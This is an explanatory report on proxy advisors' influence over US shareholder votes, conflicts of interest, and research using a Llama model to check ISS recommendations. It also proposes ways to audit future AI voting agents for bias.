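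In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, the law professors Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010) made the best-known sceptical estimate of ISS's influence. They studied uncontested director elections and the recommendations of four advisors, and estimated that an ISS recommendation moved 6% to 10% of votes after allowing for facts about the company and the director that could sway both ISS and investors. Commentators at the time credited ISS with moving anywhere from 14% to more than a third of votes, but Choi and colleagues argued that most of this was correlation. For example, ISS is likely to oppose a director who has skipped many board meetings, and so are investors who care about attendance.

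They also conclude that ISS has much of its influence as an "information agent", which gathers the facts that its clients already consider important. Suppose a fund would always oppose a director who skips meetings, but only knows about the absences because ISS reported them. An estimate of ISS's influence that controls for attendance would attribute this vote to the absences and not to ISS. That is reasonable for judging whether investors have handed over their judgement. But if ISS got the attendance record wrong, every fund that relied on it would cast the wrong vote, so their low estimate understates how many votes could share the same mistake.

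| Study | Votes studied | What it compares | Votes moved by a negative ISS recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Uncontested director elections | Recommendations, allowing for known facts about the company and director | 6–10% of all votes |
| Malenko and Shen | Say-on-pay, 2010–2011 | Companies on either side of a screening line | 25% of all votes |
| Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch | Say-on-pay, 2011 | Companies with different kinds of owners | 10–34% of smaller institutions' votes |
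| Shu | Director elections | ISS customers and other funds | 17% of customers' votes in 2012, 27% in 2017 |
| Shu | Say-on-pay | ISS customers and other funds | 18% of customers' votes in 2012, 26% in 2017 |

The percentages refer to different groups of voters. According to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (2018), institutions own 70% of US shares and individuals own 30%. Because institutions also vote far more of their shares, they cast about 88% of votes. If individuals paid no attention to ISS, a swing of 25% of all votes would be about 28% of institutional votes. That is well above Shu's 18% for say-on-pay in 2012, even though Shu looked only at funds that had bought the advice. One reason may be that other funds learn ISS's recommendations from the press. If they respond too, the gap between customers and non-customers understates the total effect.

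The advisors' influence also varies by type of vote. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reviewed the research and concluded that their influence is highest in proxy contests, votes on company-wide share plans and say-on-pay votes. Choi and colleagues studied none of these, so their low figure and the 25% for say-on-pay could both be right.

### Whether custom policies remove herding or hide it

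The advisors reply that most clients don't use the benchmark policy. ISS told a congressional committee in 2023 that clients' custom policies governed about 86% of the shares it had processed the year before, almost the same figure as in 2018. IR Magazine's *Only one in five investors vote based on proxy advisers’ policies* also reports that, of 1,086 investors surveyed by the research firm Proxy Insight, 20.6% said they used an advisor's policy, 70.9% said they used their own, and 8.5% said they left the decision to another manager.

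The one-in-five figure is a share of all the investors surveyed, but only 47% of them used an advisor. If everyone who voted by an advisor's policy was a client, about 44% of clients voted that way. The survey also relies on how investors describe themselves, and an investor could adopt most of ISS's rules and truthfully call the result its own policy.

The fund industry has made a similar case from actual votes. Paul Schott Stevens, of the Investment Company Institute, notes that funds supported 25.7% of social and environmental proposals in 2017, while ISS supported 56.5%. Funds as a whole therefore did not copy ISS, but funds that followed it on every such proposal could still have cast up to 45% of the votes, if all the votes in favour came from them.

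Hu and colleagues have much better evidence, though only for Glass Lewis. Their records cover 333 institutions and 25,046 funds from 2011 to 2017, and show which funds had custom policies and when each ballot was submitted. About 80% of the funds, holding about 90% of the assets, had custom policies. The researchers couldn't see the custom recommendations, so they inferred them from ballots submitted automatically, which contain whatever recommendations the platform filled in. Comparing these ballots with the Glass Lewis benchmark shows how often the custom advice differed from it.

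For funds without a custom policy, 95.4% of the automatic ballots matched the benchmark. The figure should be 100%, but the method wrongly classed some ballots as automatic. For funds with a custom policy, 74.5% matched. The rate fell to 58.6% on ballots with an environmental or social proposal, and to about half among institutions with more elaborate policies. Custom policies therefore change votes, especially on subjects where investors' values differ, and counting only benchmark recommendations would overestimate how uniform the advice is.

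Customising funds can still agree with the benchmark on most items, because a ballot counts as different if even one item on it differs. If every ballot had ten items, and the ballots that differed did so on two of them, these funds would match the benchmark on about 95% of items, which is the American Council for Capital Formation's threshold. The amount of customisation also varies widely. About half of the institutions that customised were in Glass Lewis's lowest category, for those making a few changes to the benchmark, and 80% to 90% of their automatic ballots still matched it.

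A vote that differs from the benchmark also doesn't show that anyone read the ballot. The clearest example is the 1.4% of funds that picked one of Glass Lewis's ready-made policies, such as those for Catholic investors or labour unions' pension plans. Their automatic ballots matched the benchmark only about half the time, yet these funds rarely voted by hand, even at contentious meetings. Every fund on the same ready-made policy gets the same recommendations, so they still tended to vote alike, but in smaller groups.

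Across the whole sample, funds submitted 36% of ballots by hand and about 64% automatically. Whatever the mix of funds, between 74.5% and 95.4% of the automatic ballots matched the benchmark, Glass Lewis's standard advice, on every item. So between 48% and 61% of all ballots were both automatic and identical to that advice. Many of these were routine, and careful readers would have voted the same way. The figure is still far above the roughly 2% of shares that belong to full robo-voters, though the two aren't strictly comparable, because one counts ballots and the other counts shares. Most automatic voting seems to happen at funds that review some ballots and let the rest go in automatically, as Matsusaka and Shu suspected.

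Hu and colleagues stress that a custom policy can free up time for the ballots that matter. When Glass Lewis opposed management on an item, customising funds increased their manual voting by five percentage points more than other funds did. This pattern held among funds with similar overall rates of manual voting, which makes it less likely that the difference arose simply because funds that care more about voting pay for custom policies. However, the study had no random variation to rule that out.

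ISS's own figures suggest that its benchmark also influences clients with custom policies. If 87% of the shares it processes follow custom policies, the other 13% could account for at most 13 points of the 25-point swing that Malenko and Shen found, even if ISS processed every share in the market. The rest would have to come from investors who don't formally use the benchmark. Some may have custom policies with the same screen on shareholder returns, and others may treat a negative recommendation as a signal to look more closely. The two figures are from different years, and custom policies may have been rarer in 2010 and 2011, the years of the swing. Even so, the share of custom policies alone doesn't show that the advisors' benchmarks have little effect.

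Custom policies thus keep clients with different rules from herding on climate proposals or on whether the chief executive should chair the board. But the same advisor still gathers the facts for all those rules, so its clients can still share its factual errors, which the Glass Lewis data can't show.

### The range, and the record that AI agents would need

A negative ISS recommendation probably shifts between 6% and 25% of all votes. The effect is near the bottom of that range in uncontested director elections and near the top in say-on-pay votes. Between a fifth and a third of US fund families copy a single source almost completely, but they cast only 1% to 2% of the votes. Partial copying is probably much more common, but nobody has a good estimate of how many shares it covers.

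It is becoming harder to measure how many investors follow the advisors. ISS no longer shares its recommendations publicly, so Iliev and Lowry (2026) had to infer them from the votes of funds known to follow ISS. The inferred recommendations are correct 99.6% of the time in the years when researchers can check them. But the technique requires many funds that follow one published policy. If an AI vendor gave each client private, tailored advice, researchers would have no common recommendation to infer. Shu's method would also fail if managers ran their own systems and wrote their own reports.

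To measure the influence of AI voting agents, researchers would need managers and vendors to deliberately keep records. For each ballot item, the record should include the model and its version, the policy or goal it received, the documents it read, and its recommendation with the time it was made. It should also show whether a person opened or changed the recommendation, and how many shares were voted each way. The record has to name the underlying model because vendors that appear independent may rent the same one.

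Such a record would still only show matching, but AI agents make it easier to test whether recommendations change votes. Nobody could have asked ISS to reverse its advice on Buffett's pay to see which funds followed, but a manager with an AI recommender can hide the recommendation on a random tenth of ballot items until its staff have entered a provisional vote, then count how many of those votes change once the staff see it. Model updates allow another test. If a vendor replaces its model in the middle of the voting season, researchers can run the old and new versions on the same ballots and find the items where their recommendations differ. If clients' votes on those items match the new version's recommendations, although the clients' policies and the facts are the same, the clients are following the model.

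## Conflicts of interest in voting advice

An investor who copies an advisor's recommendations also copies any bias in them. In the economic models, advice can be slanted even without a conflict of interest, because one set of recommendations has to suit many clients. A conflict adds the risk that the advisor profits from a vote that harms the investors who follow its advice.

### Consulting, owners and large clients

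ISS sells voting advice to investors and governance consulting to the companies whose ballot items it evaluates. Glass Lewis used to sell only to investors but now offers consulting too. Neither firm names its corporate clients. As early as 2010, the SEC acknowledged that a company might buy consulting from ISS to gain its support in a vote.

An advisor could favour the companies that pay it, or it could be harsh with companies that might then pay for help. Lux and colleagues describe two complaints about such harshness. Axcelis, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, told the SEC that ISS opposed its share plan shortly before the annual meeting and then offered to help it model alternatives. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, described a poor governance assessment that came with little explanation and a hint that useful guidance would require a substantial fee. Both accounts come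 from companies that ISS had criticised, and the criticism may have been fair. Either practice would give paying clients better recommendations than other companies, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't show which practice caused it.

The advisors' owners may have conflicts of interest too. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, owns ISS, and the Canadian private equity firm Peloton Capital Management owns Glass Lewis. An owner might want advice that favors companies it invests in or hopes to win as customers. The US debate, however, has mostly been about the owners' nationality. A December 2025 executive order directed the SEC to review both firms as "foreign-owned proxy advisors", according to BCLP's *Proxy Advisors Under Scrutiny* (2026). Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, has made a similar complaint, but he has a stake in the matter, since the advisors have recommended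 votes against his pay. Investors could learn more about conflicts from a list of each owner's investments and customers than from its home country.

Large clients can also put pressure on an advisor, because losing one giant fund manager costs it more than losing many small ones. This pressure might explain Shu's finding that advisors tend to revise unpopular recommendations, but the advisors may also be learning what their clients want, which is part of their job. A study could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the advice moves towards the clients who pay the most or towards the majority.

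### The firewall and the cases that test it

ISS says a firewall separates its consulting from its voting research. Lux and colleagues write that the firewall limits what information the two sides share, sets rules for their contact with companies and keeps analysts' pay independent of consulting sales. The advisors also point to their published guidelines, which let outsiders check a recommendation against the rule behind it.

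Lux and colleagues object that a firewall separates consulting staff from analysts but leaves the firm with an incentive to earn money from the companies it judges. Analysts can also still know which kinds of companies tend to buy consulting. If an advisor were a little lenient with all large companies, its consulting clients would benefit even if no analyst ever saw a client list.

The best-known enforcement case involved a different barrier. In 2013 ISS paid $300,000 to settle SEC charges that it had failed to protect its clients' voting information, the Associated Press reported in *Shareholder adviser firm paying $300,000 fine*. ISS neither admitted nor denied the charges. Over five years, an ISS employee had told a proxy solicitor, a firm that companies hire to gather votes, how more than 100 clients planned to vote. In return the employee got meals, an airline ticket and expensive tickets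 to concerts and sports events. The SEC said the leak was possible partly because ISS lacked sufficient controls, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *ISS To Pay $300,000 to Settle SEC Charges*. The case is evidence of weak internal controls at the time, but it doesn't show that a consulting client ever received a better recommendation.

Several newer cases are still open. Nebraska sued ISS in May 2026, alleging among other things that ISS's consulting on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters creates a conflict of interest (Nebraska Attorney General, 2026). The Iowa Attorney General makes the same allegation. Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026) reports that the SEC began its own investigation in March 2026, covering ISS's duty to advise in its clients' best interests. In September the SEC asked a federal court to enforce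 a subpoena. ISS replied in *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (ISS STOXX, 2026) that the demand was unconstitutional and would require millions of lines of data on its clients' votes. ESG Dive reports that ISS has handed over some documents, offered to anonymise data and called the request retaliatory.

The disputed data show how investors voted, but to test whether consulting work influences voting advice, investigators would need to know which companies bought consulting from the advisors and when. Lux and colleagues want the law to require advisors to publish this information.

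### What ISS did when a competitor arrived

There was no public list of ISS's consulting clients, so *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (Li, 2016) looked at what happened when Glass Lewis began covering a company that only ISS had covered before. Glass Lewis had no consulting business then, so investors could compare ISS's recommendations with independent ones. That comparison would have made any favouritism by ISS toward its consulting clients easier to notice.

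According to Lux and colleagues, a confidentiality agreement barred Li from using ISS's client list for research. The study instead treated the 1,000 largest companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, as likely clients, because ISS had said that most of its corporate clients were in the S&P 500. Li then compared changes in ISS's recommendations at these companies with changes at smaller ones.

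Suppose, using invented numbers, that ISS backed management on 80% of proposals at likely clients before Glass Lewis arrived and 70% afterwards, while its support at other companies fell from 75% to 72%. The extra toughness towards likely clients would be 10 − 3, or 7 percentage points. Subtracting the change at other companies removes the effect of anything that made ISS tougher on all companies.

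Li found that ISS became tougher on likely clients than on other companies. The effect was clear for major proposals, such as those on governance and executive pay. It was weaker in uncontested director elections, where ISS's rules are more transparent, but it reappeared for first-time nominees and at underperforming companies. Li found no effect on routine or social proposals. This pattern fits a conflict of interest, since an advisor can most easily favour a client where the rules leave room for judgement.

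Glass Lewis tended to choose larger and better-performing companies, and ones where investors' votes suggested that ISS's recommendations had been biased. ISS might have been about to correct those recommendations anyway. According to the published abstract of *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, the factors behind Glass Lewis's choices don't explain the results.

ISS's consulting clients may also have earned their more favorable recommendations, because its consultants had improved their pay plans. Li replies that this wouldn't explain why ISS became tougher on these clients once a competitor appeared.

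Using size to identify clients is a more serious weakness. Large companies have more complicated pay plans and get more press coverage, so a second opinion may expose more honest mistakes there. ISS could then have become tougher on large companies to protect its reputation for accuracy, even if it had never favoured a client. Lux and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they say the result "reveals that the prior leniency was commercially motivated". Li does say in the abstract that competition reduced ISS's favouritism towards management for most types of proposals, but repeatedly calls the bias "potential" in a longer summary.

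Li also compared proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, in cases where the recommendation was potentially biased. Companies where the proposals passed later performed marginally worse, and their executives received higher abnormal pay and more of it in cash. Potential bias was almost three percentage points less likely at companies that activist investors had targeted the year before, which suggests that other kinds of scrutiny help reduce bias too.

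Competition may not remove the problem, however. Li notes that some institutions may buy ISS's advice even if they prefer a competitor's, because a well-known advisor could help protect them in a lawsuit. Glass Lewis now also sells consulting, so it no longer provides the independent comparison that Li's study relied on.

### An AI model as an independent check

Lee and Souther (2026), in *Beyond Bias*, tried to create a new independent comparison by having an AI model apply ISS's published rules to 5,185 shareholder proposals from annual meetings between February 2009 and the end of 2021. Proxy statements print the arguments for and against these proposals, so the model could read both sides. Management opposed 98% of the proposals, so a recommendation against one was almost always what management wanted.

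Lee and Souther used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in December 2024 and that anyone can download and run. They prompted it to act as an analyst at a proxy advisory firm and answer only "For" or "Against". They gave it the proposal, the sponsor's supporting statement and the board's reply. In a second run, they added ISS's guideline for that type of proposal in that year, with ISS's name removed. They turned off random sampling, so the same prompt always produced the same answer.

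The model matched ISS on 71.7% of proposals without the guideline and 75.0% with it, but the second figure leaves out 619 proposals for which Lee and Souther found no guideline. The model matched ISS on only 43% of those. These figures imply that it matched ISS on 75.6% of the other 4,566 proposals without seeing the guideline, so adding the guideline did not improve the overall match.

| Method, on the same 4,566 proposals | Answered "For" | Matched when ISS said "For" | Matched when ISS said "Against" | Overall match |
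|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "For" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80.3% |
| Llama without the guideline | 87.9% | 89.6% | 18.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama with the guideline | 81.6% | 85.3% | 33.3% | 75.0% |
| The same, told to follow the guideline strictly | 85.4% | 88.4% | 27.1% | 76.3% |
| The same, in the role of a fund manager | 76.7% | 80.4% | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 with the guideline | 66.4% | 70.4% | 49.6% | 66.3% |

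Because ISS supported 80.3% of these proposals, a program that always answered "For" would have matched it more often than Llama did. Giving Llama the guideline raised the share of ISS's objections it caught from 19% to 33%, but also made it oppose more of the proposals that ISS supported. Either way, it was a poor substitute for ISS. Current models are much more capable than Llama 3.3 and would probably apply the guideline better, but they couldn't match recommendations that depended on facts missing from the proxy statement.

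ISS's rules have also become harder to check. Some guidelines set a firm position, while others require analysts to weigh a list of factors case by case. Lee and Souther found that the case-by-case share of guidelines rose from 15% in 2010 to 45% in 2021. The share of proposals covered by case-by-case guidelines rose from 4% to 27%, and the share covered by guidelines to "generally" support a proposal rose from 12% to 65%. Flexible rules let an advisor consider each company's circumstances, but they also make favouritism harder to detect, because either recommendation can comply with the rule. From 2013 on, the model usually matched ISS on only about 60% of case-by-case proposals.

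Lee and Souther found that each year from 2010 to 2012, ISS opposed between 27% and 41% of the proposals that its guidelines said to support without exception. They interpret this as a gap between ISS's stated rules and its conduct, but they may have matched some proposals to the wrong rule.

The results also depend on the researchers' choices. *AI Might Make a Great Proxy Adviser*, Lee and Souther's CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier draft, reported a match of about 79% and put nearly 60% of the 2021 guidelines in a broader case-by-case group. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers also told the model that it worked for ISS, which strengthened several results.

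A model trained after these votes might have learned ISS's recommendations from its training data. To reduce this look-ahead bias, Lee and Souther instructed it to use only information that predated each proxy statement. They also removed all organisations' names from the proposals and arguments. The model's agreement with ISS rose slightly, to 73.3% without the guideline and 76.1% with it, whereas it should have fallen if the model had relied on memories of particular companies. Most of ISS's recommendations are also behind a paywall, so the training data probably contained few of them. A distinctive proposal could still identify the company, but memory seems unlikely to explain most of the matches.

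Lee and Souther report that the model's recommendations help to predict how shareholders vote. With other factors held constant, support was about 1.3 percentage points higher when the model recommended voting "For" and about 20 points higher when ISS did. The model's recommendations therefore added a little information to ISS's. Part of the ISS figure comes from votes that its advice changed, whereas no shareholder saw the model's recommendations.

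Among environmental and social proposals that failed, the model's support also predicted more serious incidents of that kind at the company over the following year. ISS's recommendations didn't predict them, and neither predicted governance incidents. The result comes from only about 300 proposals. Look-ahead bias is also a bigger concern here because news of a later scandal, unlike ISS's advice, is widely available. Removing the company names would help check this result too.

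### Why the consultant result doesn't show that companies buy advice

For 507 of the 4,566 proposals, the company disclosed in its proxy statement that it had hired a governance consultant. ISS opposed and the model supported 19.9% of these proposals, compared with 12.3% of the others. The difference amounts to about 39 of the 507 proposals. The gap was still 7 to 9 percentage points when Lee and Souther compared each company with itself over time and controlled for other differences.

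The evidence for Glass Lewis is weaker. Lee and Souther write that the effect is statistically significant in all six of their models, but in the Glass Lewis model it is under one percentage point and not statistically significant.

Companies rarely name the consultant, so outsiders usually can't tell whether it was ISS. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, Lee and Souther say they are "not claiming that consultants buy favorable ISS recommendations". A company that hires a consultant may also be fighting the proposal in other ways. For example, boards that disclosed a consultant wrote longer replies to shareholder proposals and may have met with ISS to give their side.

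The consultant may also have helped the company fix the problem. Under many of its guidelines, ISS supports a request for a report unless the company already publishes the information. If the consultant persuaded the company to publish it, ISS could correctly oppose the proposal while the model failed to account for the disclosure.

The model's own mistakes are another possible explanation. ISS opposed 27% of proposals at companies with a consultant and 19% at the others. The model missed most of ISS's objections in both groups, so any increase in objections, justified or not, would produce more disagreements. A list of ISS's consulting clients with contract dates would provide better evidence, because researchers could check whether ISS's recommendations changed when a company started or stopped paying.

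### Where a conflict could enter an AI voting agent

The firms that build and sell AI voting agents have financial relationships with the companies the agents evaluate. Lee and Souther call their AI advisor unbiased because the advisor itself has no such relationships.

Glass Lewis merged in September 2026 with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analytics to financial institutions. The merged firm plans to link investment analysis, sustainability data and voting on one platform, as Dina (2026) reports in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*. Many financial institutions are listed companies, so a bank could buy data from the same firm that advises its shareholders. The firm could also benefit from votes that make companies disclose more about sustainability, if those disclosures increased demand for its data. Neither possibility shows that the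 firm's advice is biased, but clients would need to know about both to judge that advice.

Lux and colleagues argue that Broadridge's AI tool largely avoids this conflict because it extracts facts without recommending a vote. That removes the most direct way to favour a customer. But Broadridge also works for companies, and its tool could still change votes by leaving out an awkward fact about one of them. Investors could check for this by comparing the extracted facts with the original documents and seeing whether omissions are more common for Broadridge's customers.

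A manager that builds its own system avoids the advisor's conflicts but still has its own. JPMorgan's asset management arm, for example, votes on companies that may also be clients of its bank. A vendor that runs voting agents for many investors would know how they plan to vote before the meeting, the kind of information the ISS employee leaked. A firewall between the vendor's teams would not be enough if the same AI system could read the data of customers on both sides of a vote.

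The company that makes the underlying model may have a stake in the vote too. Meta's shareholders, for example, vote on proposals that its management opposes. A voting agent built on Meta's Llama would have to judge those proposals and others at Meta's competitors and business partners. The maker could train a model to favour its interests, or the model could pick up a favourable view of its maker from the training data without anyone intending it. Large shareholders in a model maker might also prefer advice that protects their investment. Running a downloaded model, as Lee and Souther did, stops the maker from changing it just before a vote but doesn't remove a preference the model learned in training.

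Lee and Souther's results combine all companies, so they can't show whether Llama favours Meta. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same proposal twice, once with the name of the model's maker and once with the name of a similar company. Suppose they did this with 100 proposals and the model changed its answer on 14, with 12 changes favouring its maker and 2 favouring the other company. If the name didn't matter, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Running models from several makers on the same proposals would help distinguish a model's favouritism towards its own maker from a general preference for famous companies.

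Whoever writes the prompt can also influence the recommendations. In Lee and Souther's table of alternative prompts, Llama supported 85.4% of proposals when instructed to follow the guideline strictly, and 76.7% when instructed to act as a fund manager with a duty to its clients. That difference of almost nine points is about as large as the gap linked to consultants, even though the proposals and guidelines were the same and neither prompt included an instruction to favour anyone. A vendor could try several reasonable prompts and keep the one whose recommendations suited its customers. Companies could also write press releases designed to sway the model.

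The choice of model can matter even more. Without a guideline, Llama supported 87% of all 5,185 proposals, while Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, supported only 8%. With the guideline, the gap on the 4,566 matched proposals was much smaller, at 82% against 66%. A detailed policy therefore reduces the effect of model choice on the vote but doesn't eliminate it.

Outsiders can check an AI voting agent more directly than they can check ISS's analysts. If the vendor keeps the exact model, prompt and documents, an auditor can rerun the system with only the company's name or the list of paying customers changed, and see whether the vote changes. The auditor would also need the prompts that the vendor tried and rejected, because the final prompt can look neutral even if the vendor chose it for the votes it produced.

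## Whether default voting policies serve the investors behind them

Even an advisor without conflicts of interest can supply a default that fits its clients badly. The default vote may lower the value of the investment, or it may differ from the vote the investor would choose if informed. Suppose a shareholder proposal would make a chemical company cut its pollution but lower its share price by 1%. An investor with $10,000 in the shares would lose $100, and might be willing to accept that loss for cleaner water if they knew the facts. If so, a fund that opposes the proposal by default protects the investment but goes against the investor's wishes, and a fund that supports it does the opposite.

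Researchers can look for the first kind of misfit in share prices. The second is harder to study because nobody can observe how an investor would have voted with more information.

### Comparing advised votes with informed ones

Matsusaka and Shu (2022), in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, looked for funds that had read companies' proxy statements themselves. Companies file these statements on Edgar, the SEC's public database, whose server logs record visitors' internet addresses. They matched the addresses to fund families and counted a family as informed about a company if it had downloaded the proxy statement before the meeting. They inferred each family's proxy advisor from the format of its voting reports. Their data cover 155 fund families, which cast over 6 million votes on 305,709 ballot items from 2004 to 2017.

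The baseline is how funds voted when they had neither downloaded the proxy statement nor hired an advisor. If reading the statement lowers support for a type of proposal, advice that replaces reading should lower it too. The table shows the support implied by the study's simplest regression, which does not adjust for differences between funds.

| Proposal | Neither reading nor advice | Read the proxy statement | ISS customer | Glass Lewis customer |
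|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose political lobbying | 26% | 13% | 40% | 22% |
| Report on sustainability | 24% | 18% | 37% | 27% |
| Let shareholders nominate directors | 61% | 45% | 76% | 57% |
| Let shareholders act without a meeting | 67% | 40% | 68% | 55% |
| Require an independent chair | 47% | 33% | 40% | 40% |

Funds that had read the proxy statement were half as likely to vote for proposals on lobbying, while ISS customers were much more likely to. On independent chairs, both advisors' customers voted more like the informed funds. Across the ten most common types of proposal, ISS's advice usually moved votes away from the informed position on seven, while Glass Lewis's usually moved them towards it on seven. Over all ballot items, advice moved votes in the same direction as information 47% of the time for ISS and 54% for Glass Lewis.

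Both figures are close to the 50% that a coin toss would score. On average, only about 20 fund families voted on each item, and one or two of them had downloaded the proxy statement. Matsusaka and Shu left out items with fewer than three such informed votes, but estimates from so few votes are still noisy. Noise pulls the score towards 50%, so the real difference between the advisors may be larger.

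A more serious problem is that funds choose which proxy statements to read. Informed funds held about 2% of the company on average, compared with 0.6% for the others, and may have opposed lobbying proposals anyway. Matsusaka and Shu therefore compared each fund family's votes in the same year at companies where it had and hadn't read the proxy statement. The effect of reading on lobbying votes shrank from 13 points to 4. When they also compared votes on the same proposal, it fell to about 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects on sustainability and political contributions also disappeared, while effects of 2 or 3 points remained on four governance issues. Matsusaka and Shu warn that these controls may remove real effects of information too, since some funds are better informed about everything. Still, ISS's advice went against the informed vote more often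 on lobbying than on any other issue, in 72% of proposals, and there is little evidence that reading the proxy statement changed how funds voted on those proposals.

Matsusaka and Shu also used circumstances that affect how often funds read proxy statements but, they argue, not what funds think of a proposal. For example, funds downloaded slightly fewer proxy statements in the busy months of April to June. From this difference, they estimate that reading lowers the chance of a vote in favour by 111 percentage points, and two similar tests gave 88 and 114. No average effect can exceed 100 points, and even 88 would mean that reading reverses most votes. The busy season probably affects votes in other ways too.

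Funds also choose their advisors. ISS's advice matters, since its customers were 36 points more likely to support a proposal when ISS did, but even without that advice they might have voted differently from funds that hire no advisor. The best evidence on this comes from a very small sample, 19 funds that switched advisors because another company had bought them. Their support for the ten types of proposal was 5 to 7 points higher under ISS.

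Other measures of how informed investors are give mixed results. Iliev and Lowry ranked funds by how much they stood to gain from doing their own research. According to *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance*, the funds with the least to gain followed 73% of ISS's negative recommendations, and those with the most to gain followed 22%. But *Decentralizing Voting Power* (2025) found that when Vanguard fund managers took over votes from a central team, they opposed management more often and backed more shareholder proposals. Most voted independently of the proxy advisors. If these managers knew the companies better than the central team did, information doesn't always make investors friendlier to management.

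Matsusaka and Shu also try to explain why funds would pay for advice that moves their votes away from their own preferences. They suggest that many funds mainly want ISS to process their ballots. ISS charged $161,000 on average for this service, compared with $69,000 for advice. Socially responsible funds care more about the advice, partly because other ISS customers copy it. ISS may therefore slant its recommendations towards these funds, as in the model by Câmara and colleagues. Socially responsible funds supported the ten types of proposal more than other funds did, and ISS's advice usually moved votes in their direction.

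This evidence is circumstantial, because the same pattern would appear if ISS had independently reached similar views, or if funds that already favoured these proposals preferred ISS. Matsusaka and Shu doubt that ISS customises much of its advice, whereas Hu and colleagues found extensive customisation at Glass Lewis. A fund that asked its advisor to support lobbying disclosure gets the vote it wanted, even if funds that read the proxy statement vote differently.

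### What share prices show

Iliev and Lowry also studied votes that were too close for traders to predict. If the better side wins such a vote, the share price should rise when the result comes out. Prices rose when a proposal supported by the most engaged funds narrowly passed, and fell when one narrowly failed. Price changes were not connected to ISS's recommendations in this way. Matsusaka and Shu confirmed this in their own data.

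ISS's advice seems more useful in contested elections than on ordinary ballots. *The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* cites a study by Alexander and colleagues, who found that share prices rose when advisors backed a dissident. ISS also has more experienced staff for contested elections.

Experience and time may matter for pay votes too. *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance* describes a study by Albuquerque, Carter and Gallani in which ISS's opposition to a pay plan predicted weaker profits, but only at companies whose financial year didn't end in December. ISS reviews the other 75% of companies during its busy season, when it relies more on temporary staff. If the workload explains the difference, an AI recommender that examines every ballot equally closely could do better, though not if the rule it applied was wrong.

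### How companies adapt to the rules

Most US public companies had to hold say-on-pay votes from January 2011. ISS and Glass Lewis had already published outlines of how they would judge pay, so boards could adapt before the first vote. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, studied 2,008 companies that held a say-on-pay vote in 2011. Pay plans that ISS opposed received 69% support on average, compared with 93% for the others, and no company with ISS's support lost. A board worried about the result therefore had good reason to change its pay plan before the vote.

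Larcker and colleagues read 733 filings that announced pay changes in the eight months before the companies' proxy statements. They found that 275 companies had made changes the advisors were known to favour, such as tying share awards to performance targets. These companies were more likely to fail a pay-for-performance test modelled on ISS's, and more of their shares belonged to funds that tended to follow ISS. About 41% of the filings contained such a change, compared with 27% in a sample from earlier years. Other companies avoided the vote. In 2011, 37 held their annual meeting in the last four days before it became mandatory, up from seven on the same days in 2010.

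Investors didn't welcome the changes. On the announcement day, the abnormal return was 0.44 percentage points lower for each change that the advisors favoured, while other pay changes had no measurable effect. For the median company, worth about $1.2 billion, that is a loss of about $5 million. Filings from earlier years showed no such loss, though the difference between the two periods was not quite statistically significant.

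The fall in price may not mean that the rules were bad. A board might tie pay to performance because it privately expects trouble, and investors might be reacting to that. Larcker and colleagues found that earnings did not worsen after the changes, which counts against this explanation. They also argue that the losses came mainly after the financial year had ended, when its results were already settled, but the average returns were almost the same, at −0.35% after the year-end and −0.27% before it. The losses also varied widely by type of change. Shares fell 2.15% on news of 21 new cash bonus plans, but only 0.10% on news of 117 changes to the payments executives would get in a takeover.

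Evidence on whether uniform rules caused the losses is mixed. *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance* reports that the losses were largest at companies that differed most from their industry's norms, which suggests that rules made for a typical company suited them badly. But Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch found that advisors sometimes depart from their own guidelines. They also found that when companies changed pay plans that ISS had opposed in 2011, share prices did not rise on the news, even when ISS then reversed its position. ISS had announced that it expected a response from any company with at least 30% of votes against its pay plan. Of the companies that reached that threshold, 72% made changes, compared with 32% of those below it.

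Robo-voters rarely decide an election, but a popular default also influences companies before the vote. A board that expects many shareholders to follow a rule can change its pay plan, win easily and leave no sign of the rule's influence in the voting record. The rule also becomes less informative as companies adapt. Once nearly every pay plan has performance targets, investors can no longer use them to tell which boards take performance seriously.

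Companies could adapt to an AI voting agent more precisely than to a proxy advisor. In 2011, boards could not reliably predict the advisors' recommendations from their published criteria, and Larcker and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in ISS's recommendations using those criteria. A company with access to the model its shareholders use could test hundreds of drafts of its proxy statement and publish the one most likely to win approval. Some drafts might improve the pay plan, but others might only describe it differently.

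### Whether funds vote as their customers would

A fund that votes as its managers wish may still misrepresent the people whose money it invests. Zytnick (2022), in *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?*, used Broadridge's records from 2015 to 2017 to compare funds' votes with those of their customers. About one in six accounts that held funds also held company shares directly, so Zytnick could see how the owners voted those shares. The comparison focuses on social and environmental proposals, where funds know little more about the company than their customers do.

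Overall, individuals and funds supported these proposals at similar rates, but similar averages can hide differences between each fund and its own customers. If one fund supports every proposal, another supports none, and half of each fund's customers are in favour, then funds and customers both average 50% support, even though each fund votes against the wishes of half its customers.

Zytnick found a similar pattern. Most funds supported between 0% and 70% of the proposals, but at nearly every fund the average customer supported about 30%. A fund that opposed every proposal would match about 70% of its customers' votes, while one that supported 70% of proposals would match only about 42% if it chose them without regard to its customers' views. Customers of funds with an explicit environmental or social mission were the exception, supporting many more of these proposals. Zytnick reports the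 same overall result in a 2024 revision.

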